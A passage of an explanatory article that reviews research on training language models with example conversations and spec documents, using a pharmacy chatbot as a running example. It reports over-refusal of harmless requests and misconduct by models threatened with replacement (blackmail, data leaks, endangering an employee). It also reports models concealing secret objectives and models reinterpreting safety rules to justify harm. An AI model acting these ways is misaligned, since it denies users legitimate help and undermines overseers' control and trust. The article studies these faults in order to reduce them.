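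*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how documents and example conversations work together. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the final fine-tuning, and a model spec is a document like Anthropic's constitution. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec. Both specs contained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one attributed them to a liking for affordable things and the other to a liking for American things.

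Both copies then received SFT on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, each copy applied the value from its own documents to other topics. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Copies trained on the documents and general instructions, but not on the cheese conversations, showed these values less strongly.

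As with the intended, broad and narrow policies, the same examples fit several rules. Before the model was trained on the examples, the documents had already changed which rule it was likely to learn from them.

The researchers also used a version of Anthropic's agent tests, in which a model that may soon be replaced can leak data or endanger an employee. Their fine-tuning conversations were single exchanges without tools. As a strong comparison, they trained models on conversations with written reasoning about the spec, but not on any documents.

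| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Documents alone also did much worse than the combination. For Qwen3, however, conversations with reasoning had already removed most of the misconduct.

The benefit was largest when there were few conversations. With 41 million tokens of documents, models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach a similar result, depending on the model and on whether the conversations included reasoning. The comparison used sets of 1,250 to 80,000 conversations. With the largest set, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents if the conversations included reasoning. These results come from one training run per setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

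This result is promising for a developer with few examples, but the documents contain over a thousand times as much text as the pharmacy's 300 pairs. The result is also not fully independent of the Claude experiments, because Kutasov helped supervise the work, which came from Anthropic's fellows programme.

### Reasons in a refusal

Two studies of over-refusal used amounts of safety data closer to the pharmacy's and separated the effect of a refusal from that of its explanation. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 pretrained models on 1,800 general examples and 200 harmful requests with refusals. One version of the data included a short reflection on the request before each refusal, and the other did not.

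Llama-2-70B answered 96% of the harmless XSTest prompts when its training data included reflections written by GPT-4, compared with 64% without reflections. It remained about as safe on harmful requests. Reflections that a model wrote for its own training data also helped, but less than GPT-4's.

Llama-2-7B refused fewer harmless prompts as the researchers raised the share of training refusals that included reflections. When asked how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), the model trained without reflections refused. With reflections in half of the refusals, it advised against killing the process and suggested restarting the computer. With reflections in all of them, it described the request as a programming task and answered it.

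But an explanation can come too late in the reply. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) combined 1,024 general examples with 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' data. They made several versions of the safety replies, keeping the requests the same and changing the wording of the explanations as little as possible. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, after training, answered prompts from two harmful and two harmless sets.

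| Safety replies in training | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 2% and 4% | 44% and 46% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then reason | 2% and 2% | 55% and 55% |
| Reason, then refusal | 2% and 4% | 60% and 54% |
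| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 3% and 2% | 66% and 60% |
| Reason only, naming the request | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

Adding a reason after a stock refusal did not reduce over-refusal, and for this model slightly increased it. Removing the refusal reduced over-refusal a great deal. A fixed opening with no refusal in it, "Thank you for asking!", was almost as harmful as a stock refusal. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from starting every reply to a dangerous-looking request in the same way. Varying the refusal undid part of the harm.

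In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to the roughly 51 training replies whose requests contained one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% when none of the replies had a stock refusal. Its answers to harmless questions about stealing were unaffected. But the model answered fewer questions about money whichever word the researchers chose.

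These results agree with those of Si and colleagues, who put the reason before the refusal. They also fit Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly changes a reply's opening words. If a refusal always starts with "I'm sorry, but I cannot", the first words determine whether the model refuses, before it has written anything about the request.

All 50 of the pharmacy's dosing replies could easily begin with "I can't advise on changing the dose". The developer might rewrite the lisinopril reply as "Half a tablet may not control your blood pressure, and dizziness can have several causes, so please speak to our pharmacist before you change anything. Pharmacist on duty: 555-0142". This version follows rule 3 and names the request. But in Kim and Kim's tests, models trained on reasons alone answered slightly more of the harmful prompts on some sets. A phrase-matching grader would also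 mark the new reply as a failure.

### Narrow examples with wide effects

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (June 2026), Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues asked how far a whole character can spread from a small set of examples. They wrote four constitutions for an AI. Three followed major ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges actions by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties and rules; and virtue ethics, which judges them by traits such as honesty and courage. The fourth described a subordinate that accepts human authority and exists to serve human goals.

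A separate model rewrote replies to harmful requests to fit each constitution. The researchers then fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B that had learned to be helpful but had not learned to refuse. Each training set had 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. The broad sets covered many kinds of harmful request, while the narrow sets covered only harassment or only illegal acts.

Before this training, more than 90% of the model's replies to harmful test requests were unsafe. That share fell by about 56 percentage points even for the least successful narrow model, the subordinate trained on harassment. The narrow models also became safer on kinds of request that the researchers had filtered out of their training data. They were still less safe than the broad models.

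The choice of constitution affected how well the training carried over. With broad training, the virtue-ethics model was the safest and the consequentialist and deontological models were about equal. With harassment examples alone, the consequentialist model was the safest. A developer choosing among the four constitutions would therefore have picked a different one depending on whether the test prompts were familiar or unfamiliar.

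These safety results have a simpler explanation than character, which is that training on a few hundred refusals can make a model refuse much more widely, whatever ethical theory those refusals express. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore also asked each model whether it would say each of 360 statements about ethics, such as that it has a duty to follow moral rules regardless of the consequences. Claude classified the replies as agreement or disagreement.

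They scored each model using two rankings. The first ranked the model's agreement with its own outlook against its agreement with the other three outlooks. The second ranked it against the other models' agreement with that same outlook. Each ranking gave 1 to 4 points, so the highest possible total was 8, and random rankings would average 5.

| Constitution | Broad training | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|
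| Virtue ethics | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

The consequentialist and deontological results are the most convincing because those models received the same harmful requests in training but moved in opposite directions on questions about rules and consequences. The virtue-ethics score is less informative because the original model already agreed with most of those statements. The subordinate character barely showed up in the scores, partly because the broad version hedged so much. Del Pinal and colleagues call their scoring method naive, and all the results come from one small, old model. A model that agrees with a statement about duty also might not act on it.

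Another study, *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026), found wide effects from fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 770 examples that gave no reasons. Each example was a short exchange about a school subject. The assistant answered a question, the user asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant replied honestly. If the answer was wrong, it said something like "No, my previous response was false." Each of 385 questions appeared twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

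The test was far from this. The model worked for 20 to 150 turns on a task such as planning a day trip, while its system prompt gave it a second, secret objective such as sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The prompt also told it never to reveal that objective. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden goal. They measured the results with the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

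Here recall $R$ is the share of secret objectives that the model admitted to, and precision $P$ is the share of its admissions that were true. The original model always denied having a secret objective, so it scored 0. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.98 over four tasks. It almost never confessed when it had no secret objective, so it had not simply learned to confess every time. Follow-up questions drew out 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model.

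This is encouraging for a rule like the pharmacy's rule 5, because a few hundred simple examples of honesty affected a long and very different task. But the model had the secret objective in its prompt, so it only had to report what it could read. It is harder to know whether it would also admit to a goal that training had given it. The method also has a drawback, because half of the examples train the model to give a wrong answer first. The pharmacy would not want an assistant that sometimes misstates a medicine's side effects and admits it only when asked. It would be safer to place the loss only on the admission, but Li, Phuong and Tan deliberately trained on the wrong answer too.

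### Reasons, variety or better responses

Kutasov and colleagues think their best datasets worked because they taught ethical reasoning as well as correct behaviour. Those datasets may instead have worked because they had better responses or more varied situations. The experiments only partly separate these explanations.

On the test-like scenarios, misconduct fell from 15% to 3% when the responses changed but the situations and the assistant's final decisions stayed similar. Greater variety in the situations can't easily explain the drop. But besides changing the number of reasons, the added instructions encouraged openness and deference to human decisions, either of which could have reduced blackmail directly.

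The results from rewriting the advice data also leave this open. Training on the rewritten responses reduced misconduct to about 1%, compared with 19% for the originals. The original responses came from a model already instructed to follow the constitution, and advice on a dilemma normally includes some reasons. If those responses gave reasons, then reasons alone weren't enough, and the quality of the reasons or their agreement with the constitution made the difference.

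Li, Wichers and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison of three specs built around the same five rules, with the same amount of training text for each. The first spec only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Both longer specs led to less misconduct than the bare rules, so some of the benefit probably came from having more detail of any kind.

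Explanations did work better against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful act. A pharmacy assistant, for example, might decide that rule 3 forbids recommending a dose in chat but allows it in a leaflet. For Qwen2.5, the rate of this fault was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

Kim and Kim also compared reasons that name the request with reasons in general terms. Both versions left out the refusal and kept nearly the same text, but the specific reasons led Llama to answer more of the harmless prompts, by 12 to 14 percentage points. The content of an explanation can therefore matter, at least for recognising where a refusal rule stops applying.

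Varying the training prompts can also help. Kutasov's team took existing RL exercises with harmful requests and added more complex system prompts and descriptions of tools that the task never needed. They did not change the users' messages or any reasons given. Training that included these versions reduced misconduct on the agent tests slightly but significantly faster. In a related experiment, placing an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses in the training data reduced misconduct more than leaving it out. The pharmacy could similarly include prompts that push the assistant to break a rule, followed by replies that keep it.

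The admissions of factual errors show that training examples can carry over even when they give no reasons. Including reasons is one of several things that help, but the results so far don't justify calling it essential.

A developer could separate these ingredients with a few versions of the same training set. Suppose the pharmacy writes its 50 dosing conversations in four ways, with the same prompts and the same decision to decline:

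| Version | What follows or precedes the refusal |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| Reason | Why this particular request needs a pharmacist |
| Padding | Equally long text with no reason, such as opening hours |
| Swapped reason | A reason taken from another conversation |

If the padded replies worked as well as the explained ones, length would better explain the result. If the swapped reasons worked as well, the model would be learning a thoughtful style rather than the link between a request and its risk. The same person should write and edit all four versions, or the quality of the writing will differ too. The developer could then measure the effect of variety by repeating the experiment with prompts from five templates and from 50.

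The test should use leaflets or another task that none of the versions include. With 60 independent prompts per version and compliance near 80%, a difference of less than about 14 points could be chance. The pharmacy would need several hundred prompts to detect a modest effect. A small business probably won't run this test, though a research group easily could.

### Later training

Even when training carries over to new situations, further training can undo the effect. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on versions of a small Claude model. One had received only general SFT. The others had first trained on documents about the constitution, and two of these then trained on high-quality conversations about harmless behaviour or about the model's values. All the versions then went through reinforcement learning on exercises designed to reduce harmful behaviour.

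The versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead throughout RL on the agent tests, questions about the constitution and the broader audit. This is encouraging, but the RL exercises rewarded the same sort of conduct as the earlier training. RL that rewards only finishing a task, or that accidentally rewards cheating, would be a harder test. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in that kind of RL.

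A longer test of constitutional midtraining used an open model with 120 billion parameters. Researchers mixed generated documents about Anthropic's constitution into ordinary training text and compared the resulting model with a control trained only on the ordinary text. They tested both models after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and then after further fine-tuning on school maths problems, which are unrelated to the models' values.

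| Stage | Reduction in blackmail compared with the control |
|---|---|
| After midtraining | 18.5 points |
| After SFT | 18.7 points |
| After fine-tuning on maths | 17.5 points |

The midtrained models' advantage over the control hardly changed after SFT, although SFT made every model more likely to blackmail. The midtrained models also kept their lead on direct questions about safety. But after SFT they lost that lead on harder tests, in which a user pushed back over two turns, values conflicted, or the prompt suggested that nobody was monitoring the model. A customer who argues with a refusal applies this kind of pressure, so a gain that lasts on simple questions may not last in a difficult conversation.

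Whether the documents included a block of explicit reasoning made little lasting difference, which is another reason for caution about the claim that reasons are essential. The experiment also didn't teach the same content through SFT for comparison, so it can't show that midtraining made the effect last longer.

None of these experiments measured how well the effect of a few hundred SFT conversations survives later training. The pharmacy's conversations come last, so no later training weakens their effect at first. But the developer may fine-tune the model again, perhaps on 200 conversations about a new delivery service. If those replies are all quick and agreeable, they could weaken the refusals. Mixing the original 300 conversations into the new training data is an easy precaution.

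Replacing the underlying model is a bigger change. LoRA's correction matrices work only with the weights they were trained with, so the pharmacy would have to train new ones for a newer model. The same 300 conversations might then produce a different policy on leaflets, because the new model starts with different tendencies. After either change, the developer needs to repeat the tests on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts.
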